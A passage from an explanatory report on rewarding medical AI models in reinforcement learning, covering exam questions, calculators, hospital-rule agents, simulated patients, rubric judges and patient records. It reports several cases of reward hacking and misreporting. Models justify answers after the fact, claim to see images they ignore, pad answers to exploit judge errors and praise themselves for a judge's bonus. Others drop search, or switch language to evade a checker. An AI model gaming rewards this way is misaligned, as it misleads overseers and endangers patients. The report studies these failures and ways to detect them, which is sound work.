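Shortcuts are a more persistent problem. After the model had learned the format, it began to state the answer at the start of its reasoning and justify it afterwards. The researchers tried penalizing this, but the model found other wordings that revealed the answer early. Later it wrote its reasoning before the section meant for it. By the end of training it mostly reasoned in the right place again, though some shortcuts remained. It never learned to check its own work, although models trained on mathematics often do.

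None of this lowered the reward, which depended only on the answer letter. But it would matter to a doctor who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. A justification written after the answer is poor evidence of how the model reached it.

### Medical calculators

Formulas avoid the guessing problem because the answer can be any number. For example, the Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates how quickly a man's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood:

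clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

A 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL has an estimated creatinine clearance of 50 mL per minute. Doctors use this estimate to adjust doses of drugs that the kidneys remove.

Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, turned 709 such formulas and scoring systems into training tasks. A program picks a formula, draws random values for the patient, computes the answer and writes a short case description. It accepts any answer within 1% of its own, here 49.5 to 50.5. The program can generate unlimited cases, and nobody has to label them. Training on about 10,000 cases raised the accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters from 25.4% to 40.8%. A model seven times its size scored 31.1% without the training. A model with 7 billion parameters improved only from 13.1% to 15.6%.

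The generated cases state the values that the formula needs, but in a hospital someone first has to find them in the patient's notes. MedCalc-Bench, an older benchmark, uses real patient descriptions to test both finding the values and applying the formula. Many of its stored answers are unreliable, however, because GPT-4 extracted the facts behind them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27% of the test answers are wrong or impossible to work out from the notes.

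Researchers had a newer model recompute the original answers, and physicians then independently worked out 50 of the most disputed ones. The recomputed answers matched the physicians' 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the originals. Both figures would probably be higher for undisputed cases. The researchers then trained one model on each set of answers. The model trained on the recomputed answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on cases that physicians had labelled.

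The formulas can also be wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) documents more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code, including incorrect coefficients in formulas for kidney and liver disease. Extra attempts cannot average out such systematic errors. The paper also argues that the benchmark mainly tests memory for formulas and decimal arithmetic. Doctors don't need either skill much, because they look up the formula and use a calculator.

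### Better scores with less use of the image

Questions about medical images look harder to answer by a shortcut, since the model should need to see the scan. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* on three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions with images, and one trained on text questions alone. They asked each version 400 questions from four benchmarks, first with the right image, then with a blank grey one, then with an image from another question.

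Training with images raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed when the researchers swapped the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The model had practised on training questions from the PMC-VQA benchmark, and its results on that benchmark suggest where the improvement came from.

| Correct answers on PMC-VQA | Original model | After training with images |
|---|---|---|
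| With the right image | 50% | 57% |
| With a blank image | 29% | 48% |
| With the wrong image | 25% | 44% |

Accuracy rose by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points with a blank or wrong one. The model had apparently learned which answers tend to go with which questions. It could then earn the reward without the image, so training did less to encourage using the image.

The models still wrote as though they were describing what they saw. In 38% to 43% of responses, they mentioned visual details but gave the same answer when the image changed. In an example from Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a model had to judge from a chest X-ray whether a liver was normal. The version trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for this, then described the liver as normal.

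An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored the image, because two different scans can both show a normal liver. The samples were also small, with 100 questions per benchmark. When *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) repeated the comparison, neither form of training significantly improved accuracy or the use of images, but the version trained with images got 54.8% of questions right without an image, more than any other model tested. The evidence that training reduces the use of images is therefore tentative, and much weaker than the evidence that many of these questions don't require the image.

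Developers can fix this by changing the questions and leaving the reward alone. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), which is not about medicine, introduced tasks that a model could not solve without visual evidence. In some, the wording stayed the same while one visual fact changed. Training on such tasks raised accuracy at finding the right target in crowded scenes from 42.5% to 87.5%. A medical version might pair the same question with two similar scans that require different answers.

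### Hospital rules written as code

Hospitals also have standing rules that staff carry out without a new decision each time. One such rule is to order 10 units of replacement potassium for every 0.1 that a patient's level is below 3.5, so a patient at 2.8 needs 70 units. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow rules like this one in a copy of a hospital's electronic records. The model could look up results and place orders, and a 1,340-line program then checked its actions. Each attempt took less than a second.

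Researchers at Centific started with an existing benchmark of 600 tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of them, because many patients needed no treatment. When the researchers trained a model on these tasks with GRPO, it learned to do nothing within 200 steps and then passed none of the tasks that required an order.

They rebuilt the benchmark with 508 tasks based on the records of about 100 real patients. They removed many of the tasks in which doing nothing was correct, which lowered the score for doing nothing to 8.9%. They also corrected a faulty date and explained formatting rules that the old instructions had left out. The new reward gave 1 for a correct result and up to 0.25 for a partly correct order. It subtracted 0.15 for an order the patient did not need and 0.20 for stopping without looking anything up.

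The change may have created the opposite bias. In the new set, 463 tasks require action and only 45 do not, so a model gets little practice at choosing not to act. The penalty for needless orders is meant to counter this, but 45 tasks is a small sample for testing whether it works.

The team then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One learned by reinforcement learning, and the other learned to imitate 354 correct demonstrations.

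| Tasks passed on a test set of 107 | All tasks | Tasks from the older collection | Tasks from the newer collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.6% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 34.1% | 18.0% | 49.2% |

Each model tried each test task four times, and reinforcement learning added about seven successes in 428 attempts. One reason the gain was small is that the untrained model never succeeded at 10 of the 19 kinds of task in the test, which left almost nothing to reinforce. Another is that some orders needed an exact identification code, which a model can learn from a single demonstration but not from penalties. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* explains that a model could try 100 wrong codes and receive the same penalty each time.

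Mantravadi and colleagues go too far in attributing the entire gap between the two methods to these obstacles, because the imitating model went through its training examples three times and the other model only once. They propose combining the methods, with demonstrations to teach the codes and reinforcement learning to teach when to act, but have not tested this.

The researchers could easily generate demonstrations from the rules that check a potassium order because those rules, like fixed rules in general, already specify the correct answer. Trial and error therefore has less to add than it does in programming, where tests can verify a correct repair without containing one, so reinforcement learning can find repairs that nobody has written.

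Larger models did much better, with GPT-5.5 passing 78.7% of the tasks through the benchmark's original interface. But through the interface the researchers had used for training, it passed only about 16% of the training tasks. Because the medical rules were the same, much of the score must depend on how a model has to format its requests and orders.

### When stopping early pays

A potassium rule tells the model what to look up. In Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, the model had to decide what to ask. They built three simulated tasks: reviewing a request for more medication, assessing a patient with acute chest or abdominal pain, and choosing a dose of a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient's true condition was hidden. The model, MedGemma with 4 billion parameters, could ask about one finding at a time and then had to choose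 an action. Its reward was

reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers wrote a table that gave every action a value for every hidden condition. An action worth 0.90 earned 0.81 when taken after three questions. The researchers had also set all the probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible strategy exactly.

In one emergency case with abdominal pain, the best strategy was to ask about four findings and then start emergency treatment, which earned a reward of 0.83. After training on the reward above, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

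Average reward can rise even when a model makes this mistake. In one of the study's test sets, 7% of patients were at high risk. If a model lost 0.66 on each of them, its average would fall by about 0.05. Asking two fewer questions of every patient would raise the average by 0.06. (Questions also help with moderate cases, so the actual trade-off is less lopsided.)

GRPO's standard formula can make the problem worse. Suppose the model chooses the right action for a low-risk patient in all eight attempts, but asks one question in four of them and two in the other four. The rewards differ by only 0.03. Now suppose that in an emergency, four attempts score 0.83 and four score 0.17. In both groups, the better attempts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Asking one fewer question then counts as much as recognizing an emergency, and low-risk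 patients are far more common.

### Rewards for steps and for final answers

A reward for the final action doesn't show which questions were useful. If a model asks five questions and chooses correctly, training reinforces all five, including any that were pointless. Researchers training models on mathematics have addressed the same problem by rewarding individual steps of a solution as well as the final answer, but someone or something then has to judge each step.

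Murphy and Saenz judged each question by how much its answer reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one condition is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The reward during training became

training reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total reduction in entropy

The constant λ sets how much weight the reward gives to information. A repeated question adds no information, so it still lowers the reward by 0.03. The researchers used the extra term only in training and tested every model on the original reward. The table shows the results for acute pain, with the trained models' figures averaged over three runs.

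| | Before training | Reward for the final action | Extra reward for informative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, all patients | 0.251 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| Average reward, high-risk patients | 0.160 | 0.098 | 0.157 |
| Moderate-risk patients with at least one near-optimal attempt in 12 | 26% | 38% | 67% |
| Questions per patient | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

Training on the final action alone raised the average result but worsened results for high-risk patients. With the extra reward, the average rose further and results for high-risk patients stayed about where they started. The best strategy was to ask about 3.9 questions, so even the model trained with the extra reward stopped asking too early.

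Only two of the 60 test patients were at high risk. Before training, the model found a near-optimal approach for one of them. It still did so after all three training runs with the extra reward, but after only two of the three ordinary runs. A difference of one patient in one run cannot show that the extra reward protects people in emergencies. The improvement among the 35 moderate-risk patients is better evidence that the model learned to ask more useful questions.

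The right value of λ depends on the task. In the dosing task, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33, so λ = 0.1 made it worth 0.033, slightly more than the penalty for asking it. The model then asked 2.67 questions per patient, close to the ideal of 2.77. It asked 1.24 at λ = 0.03 and 4.10 at λ = 0.2. But asking close to the ideal number of questions did not improve the result. Average reward was −0.036 at λ = 0.1, compared with −0.012 when only the final action counted. The best possible strategy in this task was only slightly better than always giving the same treatment, so good questions could make little difference.

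Murphy and Saenz also tried training the model separately to gather information and to act. At one point in training, this gave the best high-risk result, 0.248, but they chose that point using the test patients. By the end of training, the figure had fallen back to 0.158, and the model was asking 5.0 questions per patient.

Calculating the extra reward requires the exact probability of every condition after every answer. The researchers had these probabilities because they wrote the simulator, but for real patients someone would have to estimate them. The formula also rewards answers that reduce uncertainty even if they don't affect treatment.

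### What a high average can hide

The medication task began with a model that had already learned careful questioning from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on the final action raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 and cut its questions from 2.8 to 1.3 per patient. But for the seven high-risk patients, the reward fell from 0.195 to 0.032, a decline that a developer who saw only the average would have missed. With the extra reward for informative questions, the high-risk result was still only 0.043. These figures come from single runs.

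Demonstrations can leave the same kind of gap. In another experiment, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk examples from the demonstrations for acute pain. The resulting model had an average reward of 0.337, higher than any in the table above, but it scored −0.285 on high-risk patients. Further training with the extra reward raised the high-risk score to 0.092 but lowered the overall average to 0.236. When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce.

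Fixed rules make a good reward when following the rule is the whole task. Murphy and Saenz suggest using them for dose calculations, checks for dangerous drug combinations and reminders about monitoring. In these tasks, a program can immediately detect real mistakes. Exam answers and simulated patients can also teach useful skills, but higher scores on them are weaker evidence that patients would be safer.

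Developers can at least measure failures on rare, high-risk patients separately. If a model handled both high-risk patients in a test set correctly, its true failure rate on such patients could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 5% would take about 60 high-risk patients without a failure. If two in every 60 simulated patients were high-risk, developers would need to generate about 1,800 patients, which a simulator can do easily. The test would still cover only the emergencies someone had thought to write into the simulator.

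## Can doctors' written criteria serve as the reward?

Most patients' questions have no single correct answer for a program to match. A good reply to someone with chest pain can take many forms, but doctors can list what it should contain. Developers use such lists as rewards to train models on open-ended medical questions without waiting for clinical outcomes. A second model checks each answer against the list, and the model being trained can learn to score well by exploiting the second model's mistakes and the gaps in the list.

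### How a rubric becomes a reward

A doctor or a language model writes the rubric, the list of weighted criteria, before training, usually for one particular case. The policy then answers the question several times, and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met ÷ weight of all the criteria

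Suppose a man writes that his chest has felt tight for an hour and that he takes sildenafil (Viagra). The rubric for his case has three criteria:

- The answer tells him to seek emergency care (weight 5).
- It lists warning signs, such as pain spreading to the arm (weight 3).
- It explains the possible causes in plain language (weight 2).

An answer that covers the warning signs and causes but omits "seek emergency care" scores (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5. An answer that says only "call an ambulance now" also scores 0.5, so GRPO treats the two as equally good. A third answer meets all three criteria and also suggests taking a relative's nitroglycerin tablet. Nitroglycerin and sildenafil together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, but no criterion covers this, so the answer scores 1.0.

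Partial credit lets training continue when a pass/fail check would give no signal. If all eight answers in a group omit emergency care, their rewards can still differ because of the two smaller criteria. The model then gets better at explaining causes, but it learns nothing about calling an ambulance until one of its answers mentions doing so.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI's HealthBench, the largest well-known collection of medical rubrics, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The criteria came from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models' worst-case performance was a third lower than their average, and that the models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

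GPT-4.1 does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as often as doctors agreed with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with medical experts on about 3,200 marks, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 100 is perfect. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 79.7 and 80.9, within the range reported for doctors on HealthBench. One can't expect a judge to do better, but the doctors' range also means that doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

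In tests from September 2024, answers doctors wrote without help scored lowest, but doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors on their own. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since long answers can meet more criteria and busy doctors tend to write short ones.

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' conversations with models. At least three physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians looking for weaknesses, and that the hardest conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

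| Launch results, April 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and internet access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The top two rows use the same model, so the 11-point difference between them comes from the product around it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* asks how much of that reflects the clinical setup and how much reflects the benchmark's design. OpenAI built both the benchmark and the top-scoring product. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table.

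### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved rubrics from testing into training in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. GPT-4o, rather than doctors, wrote the rubrics, using reference answers to produce 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

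The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, a looser method than the weighted share. On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 scores that the judge gave without a rubric.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. All three rubric rows below use the looser method.

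| What supplied the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics worked about as well as doctors' rubrics, as long as the model had a good reference answer to start from. Much of the gain came from the reference answer itself. Showing it to the judge without any rubric raised the score by 7.8 points, and a rubric written without it did hardly better than that. The headline gain of 31% may also be overstated, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main test, so a model could have scored well by learning what GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

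Other researchers have tried to make rubrics cheaper or more reliable. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) replaced case-by-case rubrics with reusable general criteria and got results competitive with those from human-written rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked poorly, so the choice of general criteria seems to matter. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three different models propose criteria and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, who did not know how each rubric was made, rated these rubrics as more clinically relevant than rubrics from one model. But requiring agreement can remove a good criterion that only one model proposed, such as a warning about combining nitroglycerin and sildenafil.

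*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) changed how a judge's yes-or-no marks on each criterion become a reward. The new reward subtracted a penalty for undesirable content, raised the result to a power and added a bonus for rubrics with many criteria. With it, accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench examples rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy was 39.6% with the ordinary weighted share as the reward and 41.2% with a single overall score. No physician reviewed the answers.

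The researchers credit the bonus for long rubrics with part of this gain, but the bonus should have no effect under their training formula. The same rubric applies to every answer in a group, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. The penalty and the power are more likely explanations.

### When the judge gives credit by mistake

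Mahmoud and colleagues, who work at Scale AI like most of the *Rubrics as Rewards* team, trained a similar Qwen model on 12,519 medical questions. They trained it once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and much more expensive to run. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the model had just begun to earn credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

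| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three-model panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly earned credits that were wrong | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3% | 31.9% |
| HealthBench score at the end | 27.7% | 31.6% |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the HealthBench score had begun to fall. The judge's errors followed patterns, whereas random errors would mostly have slowed learning. In about a third of the cases where it wrongly gave credit, across medical and scientific questions, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. Such a criterion might require telling the man to call an ambulance and not to drive himself. In another fifth of the cases, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Larger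 policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weaker judge in the same way.

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a less expensive way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, which the training reward did not indicate.

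In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge so they could study one weakness at a time. A small Qwen model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge, but only 36.1 after training with a judge that gave a bonus to answers that praised themselves. When the bonus was for particular words instead, the model scored 44.4. The model never exploited a bias towards an unusual format, probably because it rarely produced that format by chance. It was quicker to exploit biases towards features that already appeared in good answers. These biases are hard to spot because the feature and the quality rise together early in training.

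A check on facts can fail too. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a model to search medical texts before answering patients' questions. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and compared them with the retrieved text. Supported claims scored +1, neutral ones 0 and contradicted ones −1.5. Each score was multiplied by the checker's confidence, and the average was used to adjust the reward.

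With a checker based on GPT-4o-mini, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the evidence. A penalty for very short answers raised the average to 216. The model then stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A small bonus for searching fixed that, but the model later began answering in Chinese, which the English-language checker could not assess properly. Instructing the model to answer in English stopped this.

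The study by Ji and colleagues is often good evidence of how a model finds one shortcut after another during training, but poor evidence that a stronger checker makes answers worse. Similarity to doctors' reference answers was 0.591 with the GPT checker and 0.600 with a weaker one. Each score came from a single training run, and Ji and colleagues accept that the gap could be noise. A third checker labeled over 97% of claims neutral, so it had almost no influence on training, yet the model trained with it scored 0.599. The rest of the reward and the required answer format probably produced most of the improvement over the untrained model's 0.538.

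### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect judge applying the rubric would still give full marks to the answer that recommends nitroglycerin. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much such gaps in the rubrics matter by comparing answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them.

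On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A model can therefore collect most of the reward by mentioning everything that might be relevant. On HealthBench, the corresponding shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

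No doctors took part in the comparison without rubrics, and the judges were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score conciseness separately. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, and it happened while the model's HealthBench score was rising.

Developers can add criteria with negative weights. Suppose they add a −10 criterion for recommending nitroglycerin to the chest-pain rubric. Under Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, an answer earns those 10 points by avoiding the mistake. The dangerous answer now scores 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and a complete, safe one scores 1.0. However, an empty reply also scores 0.5, so large penalties can encourage a model to say nothing. Someone also has to think of the mistake in advance, and an answer can be wrong in far more ways than there are facts it should include.

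Several remedies make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric varies from step to step. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also grades the answers. A constant difference between the two judges is harmless, but if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is exploiting the training judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

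*Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) gives the judge's score 60% of the weight in the reward. Another 30% depends on whether the answer names the same medical concepts as a reference answer, and the last 10% discourages the padding and repetition that the policy otherwise learned early in training. The overlap measure counts only which concepts appear, and "take nitroglycerin" and "do not take nitroglycerin" contain the same concept, so the reward still depends on the judge to tell them apart.

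### Judges that look things up

A judge model can approve a false claim because it lacks the relevant fact. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Med-TIV, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches medical texts while it checks another model's reasoning for errors. It can read a passage and search again before giving its verdict. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples per round, rewarding it when its verdict matched the stored label.

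In one test of Med-TIV, a small Qwen model answered each exam question 32 times, Med-TIV discarded the attempts it judged faulty, and the most common remaining answer became the final answer. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, accuracy was 61.0% for a single attempt, 66.4% for a simple majority vote and 75.3% with Med-TIV. For a larger Qwen model, Med-TIV improved on the majority vote by only 0.7 points.

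Search contributed little to this. In a separate comparison, a version trained without search reached 69.6%, and adding search raised that to 70.5%. Exam questions mostly test established facts that a model may already remember, so search could matter more for new drugs or rare conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not use Med-TIV as a reward, so nobody knows how reliable it would be with a policy learning to exploit it.

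A judge that relies on the literature also repeats its errors, such as the apparent benefit of 74 Gy for lung cancer in early studies.

### Helping doctors to judge

Doctors could grade the answers themselves, but they are slow and can miss errors in long, fluent text. A second model can help by listing possible mistakes for the doctor to check, a method called critique. To find the danger in the chest-pain answer unaided, a doctor has to remember that nitroglycerin interacts with sildenafil. Once the second model has pointed out the interaction, the doctor can confirm it in a reference book within a minute and add a criterion to the rubric.

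In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The idea is that a false claim should be easier to expose than to defend. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question.

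The judges in that experiment lacked information that the debaters had, much as a doctor may not have read every page of a patient's record or every trial of a drug. Debate could help in such cases, because the answer is somewhere in the documents. It is less promising when both sides can cite real studies that reach different conclusions. A doctor also needs time to follow the argument, so developers could use debate to check a sample of the judge model's decisions but hardly to grade millions of attempts.

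### When experts agree and are wrong

Even when experts all agree, their criteria reflect only what they believe will help patients. For several decades up to the late 1980s, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared that babies lying on their backs would choke. Front sleeping greatly increases the risk of sudden infant death. In 2005, Gilbert and colleagues combined the old studies and found that the evidence had pointed to this danger by 1970. They estimated that earlier action might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom alone. A rubric written in 1975 could have rewarded the advice, although a judge that searched the literature thoroughly might have flagged it.

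In other cases, no decisive evidence existed yet. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. A cardiologist writing a rubric in 1985 might reasonably have given credit for suppressing the extra beats. A judge that applied this rubric more accurately would have trained a model to recommend, more reliably, drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

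## Can the records of past patients serve as the reward?

Hospital records show what happened to patients, unlike a rubric, which lists what doctors believe will help. Suppose a patient with colon cancer received chemotherapy and was alive three years later. A developer could reward a model for recommending the same chemotherapy, for predicting that the patient would survive, or for recommending a different treatment that would have worked better. A program can quickly check the first two against the record. It can't check the third because nobody observed how the patient would have fared on a different treatment, which is what a doctor choosing between treatments needs to know.

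### Agreeing with the oncologist

In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with documented care. They used the records of 950 adults with colon cancer from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF): 665 for training, 143 for choosing the best version of each model and 142 for testing. GPT-5.2 read the oncologists' notes and extracted a structured record of each patient before treatment, along with the oncologist's plan and the reasons for it.

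The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, saw only a one-line summary of the patient. It had five turns in which to request facts, such as the stage of the cancer or the result of a genetic test, and then recommend a first treatment. A search program answered each request with the closest entry in the record. (It always returned something, even when the record lacked the requested fact.) GPT-5.2 then served as the judge model. It compared the whole attempt with the oncologist's plan and reasons, and gave up to 5 points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning:

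reward = (information + treatment + reasoning) ÷ 15 − penalties

An attempt lost 0.2 for formatting errors and 0.4 for ending without a recommendation.

The researchers trained one copy with GRPO and another with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds up the three scores before comparing attempts, so an attempt with good questions and the wrong drug can tie with one that has poor questions and the right drug. GDPO compares the attempts on each score separately and then combines the results.

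| Average on 142 test patients | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.339 | 0.571 | 0.609 | 0.512 |
| Information (0–5) | 2.12 | 2.75 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| Treatment (0–5) | 1.88 | 3.37 | 3.45 | 2.70 |
| Reasoning (0–5) | 1.93 | 2.69 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Attempts with a recommendation | 86% | 96% | 99% | 83% |
| Requests per patient | 9.0 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 38.4 |

GDPO raised the reward by 79.6%, to a level 18.8% above GPT-5.2's. About two thirds of that gap came from penalties for running out of turns, which GPT-5.2 did in 17% of its attempts. The GDPO model had been trained under the five-turn limit. The judge was also told to give attempts that ran out of turns no points for treatment. If they all scored zero, GPT-5.2 averaged about 3.3 for treatment in the attempts it finished, compared with 3.5 for the GDPO model.

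Four oncologists also tried 34 of the test cases under the same rules. Their average reward was 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO model on the same cases. The oncologists scored only 2.9 out of 5 for treatment, so they often chose something other than the documented plan. Chen and colleagues accept that several plans can be reasonable for one patient, and told the judge to give substantial credit for equivalent drug combinations. The model had trained on 665 patients from the same hospital, so it may have scored higher partly by learning the usual practices there.

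Chen and colleagues explain that no clinical time passes during an attempt in this environment, and that the model's actions do not change the patient's condition. If an oncologist prescribed a treatment and the cancer came back within a year, a model could still earn full marks for recommending that treatment and would lose points for recommending a better one.

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) tried to account for outcomes by choosing which patients to learn from. They split hospital admissions at a random point and showed the model being trained only the first part. A second model, which could also see the later part, wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric. The researchers left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so the rubrics describe care that ended well. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.9%, compared with 77.8%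 for GPT-5. It reached only 78.0% with reinforcement learning alone, and the rest of the gain came from blending its parameters with those of the original model.

Nagar and colleagues call this reward "outcome-grounded", but its medical criteria mostly check whether an answer matches what the care team did next. A patient who did well may have had an unnecessary procedure, or might have recovered without treatment. Leaving out patients who did badly also removes the examples from which a model might learn what to avoid.

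### Predicting what happened

A developer can instead hide the end of each record and ask the model for the probability, p, that the patient died within 90 days. One suitable reward is

reward = 1 − (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a death and 0 for survival. If a patient's true risk is 30%, an answer of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and an answer of 0.5 earns 0.75. Chance decides what happens to each patient, but over many patients a model earns the most by giving accurate risks. The check is fast, objective and harmless, and it uses a real clinical outcome.

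A model trained this way could learn to recognize patients in danger. But the editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* notes that a doctor can know a patient may die without knowing how to reduce the risk. An accurate prediction can even lead a doctor to take the wrong action. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care.

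### The AI Clinician

To learn which treatment is better, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared under treatments they did not receive. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids into a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, add drugs called vasopressors to raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form, die in hospital. Doctors still debate the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so similar patients receive different treatments, and researchers can compare their outcomes.

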